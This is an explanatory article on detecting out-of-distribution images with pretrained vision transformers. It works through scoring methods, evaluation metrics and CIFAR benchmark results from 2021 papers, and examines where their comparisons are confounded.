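# Pretrained vision transformers and near-perfect detection of far out-of-distribution images

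## How out-of-distribution detection is tested, and what was hard before 2021

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging a picture that belongs to none of those classes, so the system can withhold its answer or hand the case to a person. Without this check, the classifier still returns a class, sometimes with high confidence, so a network that sorts photographs of skin into twenty diseases will label a photograph of a shoe as one of those diseases.

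From 2021 onwards, researchers scored close to 100% on the easier form of this task, detecting far out-of-distribution images, by using vision transformers, a type of neural network, trained on very large image collections. The scores may be high because the networks really separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones, because their earlier training included the supposed outliers or similar pictures, or because the tests are too easy or faulty. Judging between these explanations requires knowing something about how researchers run the test and how well older networks did on it.

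### The task in one example

One test uses a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in 100 classes such as turtles, sunflowers and buses. New photographs of these known classes are in-distribution (ID). The classifier is then given images from the Street View House Numbers collection (SVHN), which consists of digits cropped from street photographs. These images are outliers because no digit belongs to a known class, and this is a far-OOD test because they look nothing like turtles or buses.

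Another test replaces the house numbers with images from CIFAR-10, a sister collection with ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. These images are also outliers, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share no classes. The test is called near-OOD because some of the classes are similar, such as CIFAR-10's automobile and CIFAR-100's pickup truck, and the photographs have the same size and much the same style.

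Images of house numbers differ from CIFAR-100 images in what they show, which is a semantic shift. They also differ in framing, texture and source. A change in properties like these that leaves the class the same, such as blurring a photograph of a turtle, is a covariate shift. Far-OOD tests usually combine both kinds of change.

Both tests follow the same procedure. The researcher trains the classifier on the known classes, then computes a single number, the OOD score, for each image in a set of outliers and ID images not used in training. The test measures how well the score separates the two groups.

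### Three scores

The network turns an image $x$ into a feature vector $z$, which is a list of numbers. A final layer then turns $z$ into one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

The simplest score, which Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced in 2016, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the classifier's confidence in its top class:

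$$\mathrm{MSP}(x)=\max_c\, p(c\mid x)$$

A low MSP marks a likely outlier. The Mahalanobis distance ignores the classifier's answer and asks where the feature vector lies relative to the training data:

$$M(x)=\min_c\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of the training images in class $c$. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how widely, and in which directions, training images scatter around their own class averages. Dividing by it gives more weight to differences in directions where the training images vary little.

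Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use this version, with one covariance matrix for all classes, and negate it so that high values mean "known". Koner, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues (2021), in *OODformer*, estimate a separate matrix for each class, so two papers' "Mahalanobis" results may come from different formulas.

The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score drops class averages altogether. It is the distance from $z$ to the $k$-th closest training vector $z_{(k)}$:

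$$r_k(x)=\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert$$

Many implementations first rescale every vector to length one. The example below skips that step.

Suppose a toy classifier has two classes, turtles and sunflowers, and represents each image by a feature vector of two numbers. The four training images of turtles have feature vectors (2, 0), (6, 0), (4, 1) and (4, −1), and the four of sunflowers have (−2, 0), (−6, 0), (−4, 1) and (−4, −1). The class averages are (4, 0) and (−4, 0), and the shared covariance matrix has 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The turtle logit is half the first coordinate, and the sunflower logit is minus half of it. A test image of a house number has the feature vector (3, 3).

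- **MSP.** The logits are 1.5 and −1.5. The turtle probability is $e^{1.5}/(e^{1.5}+e^{-1.5})$, or 0.953.
- **Mahalanobis.** The house number lies (−1, 3) away from the turtle average. Half of (1 ÷ 2 + 9 ÷ 0.5) is 9.25. The same sum for the sunflower average gives 21.25, so the score is the smaller value, 9.25.
- **kNN, with k = 2.** The closest training image, the turtle at (4, 1), is 2.24 away. The second closest, at (2, 0), is 3.16 away, and that is the score.

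These numbers mean little without a comparison, so take an ordinary new turtle at (3, 0) as well.

| Score | House number at (3, 3) | Turtle at (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP (low = outlier) | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Mahalanobis (high = outlier) | 9.25 | 0.25 |
| kNN, k = 2 (high = outlier) | 3.16 | 1.41 |

MSP cannot tell the two apart, because the final layer uses only the first coordinate. Both distances can, but only if the network has kept the second coordinate, which it doesn't need for separating turtles from sunflowers. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a similar two-dimensional picture to show that training on class labels alone may discard exactly the properties that would expose an outlier. If that happened here, the house number would also land at (3, 0), and no score computed from $z$ could detect it. Most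 of the progress described below came from better features rather than better scoring formulas.

### AUROC and FPR95

Two measures summarise the results of a test. The first, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen outlier gets a more outlying score than a randomly chosen ID image. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

Suppose five ID images have Mahalanobis scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.5 and 3.5, and five outliers have scores of 1.0, 4.2, 5.1, 6.4 and 9.3. The outlier has the higher score in 23 of the 25 possible pairs of an outlier and an ID image, so AUROC is 23/25, or 92%. In the other two pairs, the outlier at 1.0 scores lower than the ID images at 1.5 and 3.5.

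AUROC requires no threshold, but a deployed system needs one. FPR95 (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) is the share of outliers the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept at least 95% of ID images. With only five ID images, it must accept all five, so it accepts every score up to 3.5. That includes one of the five outliers, the one at 1.0, so FPR95 is 20%.

That calculation treats ID images as the positives, as *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples via Conditional Distribution Entropy with Optimal Transport* (2024) does. Fort and colleagues treat outliers as the positives, so their threshold must catch 95% of the outliers, and FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged. On the same ten images, the threshold drops to 1.0 and two of the five ID images are wrongly flagged, so FPR95 is 40%. AUROC is 92% under either convention. FPR95 figures from different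 papers are therefore comparable only if the papers define it the same way, and the definitions can be muddled. Winkens and colleagues define FPR95 in words as the chance of correctly identifying an outlier, although lower values are better in their table. Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, report the share of outliers rejected, which is the complement of FPR95 with ID images as the positives, and call it TNR at 95% TPR.

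A detector with a high AUROC can still make many errors. With CIFAR-100 as the known set, the network of Winkens and colleagues reached an AUROC of 95.6% against images of house numbers, but its FPR95 was 23.3%. Against CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 78.3% and its FPR95 was 81.8%.

### Where the features come from

Before 2021 most detectors ran on convolutional networks, which compute features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The usual example is the residual network (ResNet). A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and uses attention to relate every patch to every other. A 224×224-pixel image cut into 16×16-pixel patches yields 196 patches. The transformer adds a vector called the class token to the patch sequence. This token gathers information from all the patches and usually serves as the feature vector $z$.

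Transformers have few built-in assumptions about images, and Koner and colleagues call training on large datasets a necessary precondition for most uses of them. This first stage, on a large general collection of images, is called pretraining. Researchers can then fine-tune the network, which means training all of it further on the known classes, or they can leave it unchanged and use its feature vectors as frozen features. A linear probe is a single classification layer trained on top of frozen features. The choice affects how to interpret a detector's results, because frozen features come entirely from pretraining, while fine-tuning reshapes the features around the known classes.

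Pretraining can also be either supervised or self-supervised. In supervised pretraining, the network learns to predict the category that people have assigned to each image. Self-supervised pretraining uses no labels and takes its targets from the images themselves. Contrastive training, the self-supervised method that Winkens and colleagues used, makes two altered copies of each photograph, for instance by cropping it and changing its colours. The network learns to give the two copies similar vectors that are far from those of other photographs. To do this well, it has to distinguish photographs even within a class, so it keeps properties that class labels would let it drop. In Meta's DINO models, which are also self-supervised, one copy of the network learns to match another copy's output for a different view of the same image.

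CLIP, a model from OpenAI, falls between the two. It learns to match images with the text that accompanied them online. It maps images and text to vectors in the same space, so a user can build a classifier from class names alone by comparing an image's vector with the vectors for "turtle", "bus" and so on.

Five pretraining collections recur in the literature.

| Collection | Approximate size | Origin | Training signal |
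|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 1.3 million images, 1,000 classes | Web photographs, checked by people against category names | Class labels |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million images, 21,000 classes | The wider ImageNet collection behind ImageNet-1k | Class labels |
| CLIP's training set | 400 million image-text pairs | The internet | Accompanying text |
| LVD-142M (for DINOv2) | 142 million images | Web images selected for their likeness to curated collections, ImageNet among them | None |
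| LVD-1689M (for DINOv3) | 1.7 billion images | Public Instagram posts | None |

CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, and even the smallest pretraining dataset in the table is about 25 times larger. The labels also don't always mean the same thing from one dataset to another. A network needs far richer features to separate 21,000 categories than to separate 100, which weakens the objection that labelled training discards too much information. The larger number of categories also makes it more likely that pretraining included cats, trucks or street signs.

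### Telling near from far

Fort and colleagues define the difficulty of a test by how close in meaning the outliers are to the known classes. In practice, researchers usually judge this by inspection and label a whole collection of outliers as near or far. This is crude because one collection can contain both kinds. With CIFAR-10 as the known set, the outliers in CIFAR-100 include leopards, which resemble cats and dogs, but also oranges and oak trees, which resemble nothing in CIFAR-10.

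Winkens and colleagues proposed a measurement, the confusion log probability (CLP). It estimates how often a good classifier would mistake the outliers for known classes even after training on both. First, they put the known classes and the outlier classes into one long list and trained an ensemble of five ResNets to tell all of them apart. The full list had 486 classes, from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, a collection of scene photographs called Places365, and random noise. Then they took outlier images that training had not used and added up, for each one, the probability that the ensemble assigned to the known classes. Averaging over those images and taking the logarithm gives

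$$\mathrm{CLP}=\log\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\ \sum_{k\in \mathrm{known}} c_k(x)\right)$$

where $D$ is the set of outlier test images and $c_k(x)$ is the ensemble's average probability for class $k$. Values closer to zero mean nearer outliers. If the logarithm is the natural one, a CLP of −2.6 means that the ensemble puts about 7% of its probability on known classes, and −8.6 means about 0.02%.

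The next table gives the range of CLP over the classes in each outlier collection and the AUROC that Winkens and colleagues obtained for each pair of in-distribution and outlier datasets.

| Known set | Outliers | CLP, lowest to highest class | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | −4.5 to −2.6 | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365 | −12.1 to −4.4 | 82.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | −8.6 to −6.4 | 95.6% |
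| CIFAR-100 | Random noise | −15.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | −7.4 to −0.8 | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | −12.3 to −7.6 | 99.5% |

Every CIFAR-10 class is nearer to CIFAR-100 by CLP than any digit is, so the measure separates the two halves of the running example. It is less reliable elsewhere. Places365 contains classes with a lower CLP than any digit, yet as a whole it was much harder to detect than SVHN. Winkens and colleagues also caution that their classifiers separate the distant collections almost perfectly, so the order of those collections depends on very small probabilities that may not be accurate. CLP also reflects visual resemblance more than meaning. In their analysis, the CIFAR-100 classes "orange" and "apple" were closer to house numbers than to the rest of CIFAR-100.

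The same paper argues that near outliers matter more in practice, because a diagnostic system will often encounter patients with unusual combinations of disease but seldom the output of a completely broken sensor.

### The record before 2021

Distant outliers were once difficult to detect. Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019 that generative models, which learn to estimate how probable an image is, often assigned higher probability to images of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs they were trained on. Classifier confidence worked somewhat better, but for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, Sastry and Oore measured an AUROC of only 79.5% for MSP against house numbers.

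Their own method closed most of that gap. For each layer of the network they computed Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of feature channels are active together. They stored the smallest and largest value of each entry over the training images assigned to each class. At test time they added up how far an image's values fell outside the range for its predicted class. The method needs no outliers for tuning and no retraining. With networks trained only on CIFAR-100, it reached 96.0% against house numbers with a ResNet and 97.3% with DenseNet, another convolutional network. Against resized scene photographs from the LSUN dataset, it passed 99% with both.

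Fort and colleagues, citing Sastry and Oore, describe several methods as reaching close to 99% on house numbers. That is slightly high for CIFAR-100, where the best figure in Sastry and Oore's comparison is 98.4%, from a Mahalanobis detector tuned on a sample of the test outliers. Such tuning makes a large difference. ODIN, a method that rescales the logits and slightly alters the input image, scores 93.9% in their comparison, with the same kind of tuning, and 60.9% in the one that Koner and colleagues compiled. People who deploy a detector will rarely have a sample of the outliers to come, so the untuned figures are the fairer guide.

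Koner and colleagues compare how methods that preceded their transformer perform on the two halves of the running example. CIFAR-100 is the known set throughout, and the figures are AUROC.

| Method | Against SVHN (far) | Against CIFAR-10 (near) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 78.9% | 78.0% |
| ODIN | 60.9% | 77.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 94.5% | 55.3% |
| Residual flows (a learned density model of the features) | 97.5% | 77.1% |
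| Outlier exposure (extra training on other outliers) | 86.9% | 75.7% |
| Contrastive plus labelled training (Winkens and colleagues) | 95.6% | 78.3% |
| SSD+ (contrastive training that uses class labels) | 98.2% | 78.3% |

In the far column, scores rise by almost twenty points from the MSP baseline to SSD+. In the near column, most scores stay close to MSP's 78%, and the Mahalanobis distance scores far lower. Winkens and colleagues report 77.5% for that method, again after tuning on labelled outliers. Some methods that detected house numbers very well did poorly on CIFAR-10. The Gram-matrix detector scores 67.9% on CIFAR-10 according to Winkens and colleagues, and Sastry and Oore acknowledge that it does not perform well on near outliers.

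One of their experiments suggests why. When they restricted the detector to one block of layers at a time, the early layers separated known images from outliers much better than the late ones. Early layers respond mostly to edges, colours and textures, and other researchers use Gram matrices to capture the visual style of a picture. Such a detector can reject house numbers by their unusual texture alone. Automobiles in CIFAR-10 and buses in CIFAR-100 have much the same texture, so texture does little to distinguish them.

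Experiments by Winkens and colleagues also suggest that detection depends on the features. With ordinary training on CIFAR-100 labels and a Gaussian density score close to the Mahalanobis distance, their network scored 63.9% against CIFAR-10. Adding either contrastive training or label smoothing, which softens the training targets and tightens the class clusters, raised the score to between 72% and 74%. Using both raised it to 78.3%, which they believed was a new best. With CIFAR-10 as the known set, the improved network still failed to separate pickup trucks and buses from the automobiles and trucks in its training data.

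Fort and colleagues give 85% as the previous best on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. That figure comes from a single paper by Zhang and colleagues (2020), who attached a density model to the classifier and trained the two together. Most other published methods scored at least seven points lower. Changing only the scoring formula has continued to bring little improvement. In the near-OOD comparison for CIFAR-100 in *RankOOD* (2025), MSP and two alternatives all score between 80.1% and 80.9%.

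A network trained only on CIFAR-100 could already detect images of house numbers with an AUROC of 96% or 97%, so a similar score from a pretrained transformer would be little evidence of what pretraining had added. Detecting CIFAR-10 images was harder and left far more room for improvement. Fort and colleagues concentrated on that task, and a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k raised the AUROC to 96%.

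## The 2021 results on CIFAR: what was measured and what was new

Fort and colleagues reached 96% by changing only the network, keeping an ordinary classifier and two existing scores, MSP and the Mahalanobis distance. They took vision transformers pretrained to classify ImageNet-21k, fine-tuned the whole network on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and used outliers only for testing. They took the vector just before the final layer as each image's feature vector and computed both scores.

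Researchers often crop, flip or recolour training images at random, a practice called data augmentation. Fort and colleagues did not use it in fine-tuning because they found that the network generalised better and produced better features without it. They give no figures for that comparison.

The 2021 experiments used two transformers. ViT-B/16 is a base-sized model with 16×16-pixel patches. R50+ViT-B/16 is a hybrid that passes the image through a ResNet-50 before the transformer. The hybrid classified 91.71% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly, and the plain ViT 90.95%. The far-OOD results appear to come from the hybrid, because the accuracy listed beside them is 91.71%.

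Fine-tuning also contributed to the detection results. To show this, the authors projected feature vectors onto two dimensions for two known classes, sunflowers and turtles, and one outlier class, CIFAR-10's automobiles. In a small ResNet trained only on CIFAR-100, the groups overlapped. In the pretrained transformer before fine-tuning, the classes were distinct, but the Mahalanobis distance did not clearly mark the automobiles as outliers. After fine-tuning, the known classes formed tight clusters and the automobiles lay far from them. The authors suggest that pretraining makes a classifier less prone to shortcut learning, which means relying on whichever feature is enough for the training task. For example, the toy classifier needed only one coordinate to separate turtles from sunflowers, and it would be taking such a shortcut if it discarded the other.

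### Scores against distant outliers

The table gives the results for the fine-tuned transformer. Textures is a collection of photographs of surface patterns. FPR95 is the share of known images wrongly flagged, following the authors' convention.

| Known set | Outliers | Mahalanobis AUROC | Mahalanobis FPR95 | MSP AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.58% | 1.90% | 98.77% |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 99.97% | 0.05% | 99.59% |
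| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 98.51% | 4.54% | 97.14% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 97.80% | 8.42% | 97.15% |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 99.03% | 4.27% | 96.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365 | 93.95% | 29.22% | 88.37% |

"Near-perfect" describes the CIFAR-10 results better than the CIFAR-100 results. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the detector wrongly flagged about one in twelve known images to catch 95% of the SVHN house numbers, and more than one in four to catch 95% of the Places365 scene photographs. Fort and colleagues count SVHN and Textures as far-OOD and treat Places365 as a harder case. The score of 93.95% on Places365 was still a large improvement on the 82% that Winkens and colleagues had reported.

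Fort and colleagues also give FPR95 for MSP (13.05% for CIFAR-100 against SVHN, for example), but those figures may follow the opposite convention, judging by the area under the precision-recall curve in the same results. Unlike AUROC, this measure depends on how many images are in each group and which group counts as positive. For CIFAR-100 against Places365, it is 99.78% with the Mahalanobis distance and 39.57% with MSP, although the two AUROCs are less than six points apart. Swapping the positive group would produce such a gap, because Places365 is far larger than the CIFAR-100 test set. The AUROC figures are safe to compare in either case.

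### What the scores mean for a million images

Whether an AUROC of 99.58% means the problem is solved depends on how rare outliers are. Suppose a system built on the CIFAR-10 classifier processes a million images, of which one in 1,000 shows a house number and the rest show known classes. The counts below assume a threshold that catches 95% of outliers.

- **Outliers.** There are 1,000. The detector catches 950 and misses 50.
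- **Known images.** There are 999,000. The detector wrongly flags 1.90% of them, or about 19,000.

A person checking the flagged images would therefore find one real outlier in every 21. In general, if outliers make up a share $\pi$ of all images, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{0.95\,\pi}{0.95\,\pi+\mathrm{FPR95}\,(1-\pi)}$$

With CIFAR-100 as the known set, FPR95 rises to 8.42%, which would mean about 84,000 false alarms and one correct flag in 90. Against Textures, the CIFAR-10 detector would raise about 500 false alarms, and roughly two flags in three would be correct. The Textures estimate is shaky because it relies on an FPR95 of 0.05%, which is five of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set.

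A much larger share of the same detector's flags is correct when outliers are common, about 85% if one image in ten is a house number. The benchmark is more favourable still, with about 26,000 house numbers to 10,000 CIFAR images. A deployed system could use a stricter threshold, but it would miss more outliers. The summary figures do not include the scores needed to work out how much this would help.

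### A second group, and the record before pretraining

Koner and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment in the same year. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/16, which they call OODformer, for 50 epochs (passes through the training set) and scored images by their Mahalanobis distance. They used data augmentation, which Fort and colleagues did not, and a different version of the Mahalanobis formula. They describe the pretraining data as ImageNet-21k in one place and as ImageNet in another.

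Both groups' results appear below beside those of SSD+, the strongest earlier method for detecting images of house numbers in Koner and colleagues' comparison. In *SSD*, Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021) trained the SSD+ network only on the known classes, using contrastive training that treats all images in a batch with the same label as matching pairs. They then clustered the features and measured the Mahalanobis distance from each image's features to the nearest cluster. All figures are AUROC.

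| Known set | Outliers | SSD+, no pretraining | Fine-tuned ViT hybrid | OODformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (far) | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN (far) | 98.2% | 97.8% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 93.4% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 78.3% | 96.2% | 96.1% |

The pretrained transformers did not consistently outperform SSD+ at detecting images of house numbers. SSD+ beat both transformers with CIFAR-10 as the known set and scored between them with CIFAR-100. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that many methods score highly on far-OOD tests.

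The transformer did worse than an earlier detector on some other distant outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the known set, OODformer scored 94.6% against resized scene photographs from LSUN and 92.5% against resized ImageNet pictures. Both figures are lower than its 96.1% against CIFAR-10, which is supposed to be the harder test. Sastry and Oore's Gram-matrix detector had passed 99% on the LSUN photographs without pretraining.

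The new result was on the near-OOD tests. With CIFAR-100 as the known set, the previous best was 85%, from Zhang and colleagues, meaning that their detector failed to rate a CIFAR-10 image as more outlying than a CIFAR-100 image in 15 of every 100 pairs. Fort and colleagues reduced that to fewer than four. Koner and colleagues claim a larger gain, 17.8 points, but they measure it from the 78.3% of SSD+ and leave the work of Zhang and colleagues out of their comparison. The two groups used different fine-tuning recipes and scored within 0.2 points of each other on both near-OOD tests, so a lucky choice of settings is an unlikely explanation for the gains.

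The gain didn't depend on the Mahalanobis distance either. MSP alone reached about 92% on the fine-tuned hybrid, seven points above the previous best, and the Mahalanobis distance added four more. Sehwag and colleagues offer a reason why scaling by the covariance matrix helps. In their own feature space, the directions in which the training images varied most were the worst at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, and the Mahalanobis distance scales those directions down.

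Near-OOD detection was still unreliable. The detector with 96.23% AUROC wrongly flagged 18.73% of CIFAR-100 images when set to catch 95% of CIFAR-10 images. Fort and colleagues raised the AUROC further, to about 99%, by also giving the detector a few labelled outliers.

### Architecture, pretraining data and labels

The main experiment combined a transformer with pretraining on a large labelled collection, so the authors tested other networks to separate the effects of the two. BiT (Big Transfer) is a family of ResNets pretrained on ImageNet-21k. MLP-Mixer, pretrained on the same collection, cuts the image into patches as a ViT does, but it combines information across patches with fully connected layers instead of attention. The authors fine-tuned each network on CIFAR-100 and measured how well it detected CIFAR-10 images as out-of-distribution.

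| Network | Pretraining | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Mahalanobis AUROC | MSP AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT R50x1 | ImageNet-21k, labels | 87.01% | 81.71% | 81.15% |
| BiT R101x3 (deeper and wider) | ImageNet-21k, labels | 91.55% | 90.10% | 83.69% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | ImageNet-21k, labels | 90.40% | 95.31% | 90.22% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k, labels | 90.95% | 95.53% | 91.89% |
| ViT-B/16, stopped early | ImageNet-21k, labels | 88.71% | 93.05% | 88.82% |
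| DINO ViT-B/16 | No labels | 88.95% | 88.78% | 81.25% |

Classification accuracy does not explain the ranking. The larger BiT classified CIFAR-100 slightly better than ViT-B/16, yet its AUROC was more than five points lower. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k was also not enough by itself, since the smaller BiT fell short of the 85% that Zhang and colleagues had reached without it. All four architectures were pretrained on the same images, so earlier exposure to images like the outliers cannot fully explain a high score, though it may be necessary for one.

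Koner and colleagues made a similar comparison, using CIFAR-10 as the known set and CIFAR-100 as the outliers. Their smaller transformers are versions of DeiT, a variant of ViT trained on ordinary ImageNet with stronger augmentation.

| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, no pretraining | 95.7% | 87.8% |
| ResNet-101, pretrained | 98.0% | 90.1% |
| DeiT-T/16, 5 million parameters | 95.4% | 94.4% |
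| DeiT-S/16, 22 million parameters | 97.6% | 96.6% |
| ViT-B/16, 86.5 million parameters | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| ViT-L/16, 307 million parameters | 98.8% | 99.1% |

The smallest transformer detected outliers better than a pretrained ResNet-101, even though the ResNet classified images more accurately. Pretraining gave the ResNet only 2.3 points, and part of that may come from image size, because the pretrained ResNets were given CIFAR images enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels a side. Koner and colleagues noticed that enlargement improved both accuracy and detection.

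The larger gaps reported in OODformer, such as 73.7% for a ResNet and 96.1% for the transformer with CIFAR-100 as the known set, need more care. The CIFAR-10 figures in that comparison match those of the ResNet-101 without pretraining, so the contrast is probably between a pretrained transformer and a ResNet trained from scratch. OODformer also reports AUROCs of 98% or more with 30 ImageNet classes as the known set, but its network had already learned those classes in pretraining, unlike a ResNet trained from scratch.

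BiT scored 95.52% and 94.55% on the same CIFAR-10 test, about five points above Koner and colleagues' pretrained ResNets. A larger pretraining dataset may be the reason, but the two groups also fine-tuned differently. Neither group trained a transformer on CIFAR alone, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from pretraining.

Koner and colleagues attribute the results to attention, which they argue lets a transformer gather the parts of an object from across the image. In their illustration, attention concentrates on the truck in one picture but spreads to the sky and water in an outlier picture of a mountain. Two pictures are weak evidence, and the MLP-Mixer result counts against a special role for attention, since that network has none and came within 0.3 points of ViT-B/16 on the Mahalanobis score. Both networks cut the image into patches and combine information from all of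 them, so Koner and colleagues may be right that the whole image matters, even if attention is not essential.

### The confounded test of labels

To test whether the labels in ImageNet-21k mattered, Fort and colleagues fine-tuned DINO, a transformer pretrained without labels, on CIFAR-100. It ended up less accurate than the ViT pretrained with labels, so they also stopped fine-tuning a labelled ViT early, at about the same accuracy as DINO. The early-stopped ViT scored 93.05% on out-of-distribution detection and DINO scored 88.78%. They attribute the 4.3-point difference to supervision.

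That conclusion requires both networks to have seen the same images. Fort and colleagues state that DINO was pretrained on ImageNet-21k. But DINO's creators, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), write in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* that they pretrained their models on ImageNet, which they elsewhere call ImageNet-1k. The model description *Vision Transformer (base-sized model, patch size 16) trained using DINO* also gives ImageNet-1k as the training data, though this source is second-hand because staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, wrote it.

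If so, DINO had learned from about 1.3 million images and the ViT trained with labels from about 14 million. The 4.3-point gap could come from the labels, the larger number of images, their wider range of subjects, or some combination of these.

Fine-tuning may have put DINO at a further disadvantage. Caron and colleagues fine-tuned a DINO transformer of the same size to 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100, while Fort and colleagues reached 88.95%. Caron and colleagues followed an established recipe, and they warn that results vary considerably with settings such as the learning rate. In their own comparison, where both networks had seen only ImageNet-1k, DINO slightly outperformed a transformer pretrained with labels, 91.7% to 90.8%. DINO's lower accuracy in Fort and colleagues' experiment therefore wasn't an inevitable result of training without labels. Caron and colleagues didn't measure outlier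 detection, so their comparison doesn't show that labels are useless for it.

A fair test would pretrain one ViT with labels and one without on the same images, then fine-tune both to the same standard. The existing test shows only that a transformer pretrained without labels, and probably on a tenth of the images, beat the previous best of 85% with the Mahalanobis distance but not with MSP.

### The authors' test of themselves

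To measure how hard the near-OOD task is for a person, Fort and colleagues built a small program that showed 20 images at a time, drawn with equal probability from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The person's task was to click every image from one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Three sessions in April 2021 covered 3,780 images and gave AUROCs of 96.14%, 95.67% and 96.03%, with a weighted average of 95.90%.

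The human score is almost the same as the network's 96.23% with CIFAR-100 as the known set, but the person had to remember only ten classes, while the network had to know 100. The paper acknowledges that this made the human task easier. The closer comparison is with the network's score of 98.52% when CIFAR-10 was the known set.

The format also put the human at a disadvantage. Each click gave a yes-or-no answer, and the AUROC of such answers is the average of the share of known images accepted and the share of outliers rejected. The network's score ranks images by degree, so a slight error on a borderline image lowers its AUROC only slightly. A person who rated each image from one to ten might do better than 96%. Fort and colleagues do not claim to have measured the best possible human performance.

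The testers saw no training images and relied on knowing what a cat or a truck looks like. The authors liken this to the familiarity a transformer acquires from the breadth of its pretraining. Someone who rejects an orange as an outlier because they recognise it is relying on having seen oranges before.

### What the network got wrong

The authors also looked at the outliers closest to the known classes by Mahalanobis distance. With CIFAR-100 as the known set, these included CIFAR-10 images of a fox labelled as a cat, a kangaroo labelled as a deer and a tractor labelled as a truck. CIFAR-100 has classes for foxes, kangaroos and tractors, so the network was right to treat these images as known, but the test counted this as an error. This is ID contamination, the presence of known classes in a set that should contain only outliers.

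Automobiles and trucks that the network placed among buses and streetcars came next. Some of these confusions come from the class definitions. CIFAR-10's automobile class includes many vans, which CIFAR-100 puts in its bus class. CIFAR-10's truck class and CIFAR-100's pickup truck class also contain very similar vehicles. Fort and colleagues conclude that this overlap limits the score any detector can reach.

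Among the house numbers, the hardest cases were a 2, a 5 and a 6 in unusually wavy lettering, which landed near CIFAR-100's worms. Another digit, blurred against a deep blue background, landed near the clouds. The authors consider these plausible mistakes that a person might make. That is a fair description of the pictures, but they are a handful of cases chosen from the extreme end of the ranking, and a wavy digit resembles a worm only in shape.

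All of these examples are outliers that the detector nearly accepted. The authors show none of the known images that it wrongly flagged. At the 95% threshold, there would be about 840 of these among the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images when the outliers are house numbers, and about 1,870 when they are CIFAR-10 images. A few mislabelled foxes and kangaroos cannot explain the 1,870, because the detector can already miss 5% of the outliers, or 500 images, at that threshold. The vehicles might explain more of them, since automobiles and trucks make up a fifth of CIFAR-10.

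## First view: pretrained models really do separate unfamiliar images

On the first view, pretrained models score highly because they really do separate unfamiliar images from the known classes. A network trained only on the known classes may discard features that would distinguish an outlier from them. Broad pretraining gives the network many more features, so an unfamiliar image that differs in some of them is represented away from the known classes, and a distance score can detect it.

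### Why extra features help

The toy classifier of turtles and sunflowers can illustrate the effect on a whole test. Suppose its first feature runs from petals (negative) to shell (positive), and its second measures how much of the image consists of print-like strokes. Turtles and sunflowers have hardly any such strokes, so a network trained only on those two labels doesn't need the second feature, but one that has to separate thousands of categories probably does, for instance to tell a road sign from a blank metal plate.

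The next table compares Mahalanobis distances for a network that kept only the first feature and one that kept both. The class averages and covariance matrix are the same as before.

| New image | Feature vector | Distance, first feature only | Distance, both features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | (3, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Turtle | (5.5, −0.5) | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Sunflower | (−4.5, 0) | 0.06 | 0.06 |
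| House number | (4.4, 3) | 0.04 | 9.04 |
| House number | (−5.2, 2.5) | 0.36 | 6.61 |
| House number | (2, 2) | 1.00 | 5.00 |

With one feature, the house number has the larger distance in five of the nine possible pairs, an AUROC of 56%. With both features, it has the larger distance in all nine, an AUROC of 100%.

Pretraining doesn't need to have included house numbers, only some category for which strokes matter. But an outlier with a shell-like shape and no strokes would still sit among the turtles, and the network would need a third feature to separate it. The more features the network has, the more likely it is that at least one differs for an outlier, especially a distant one.

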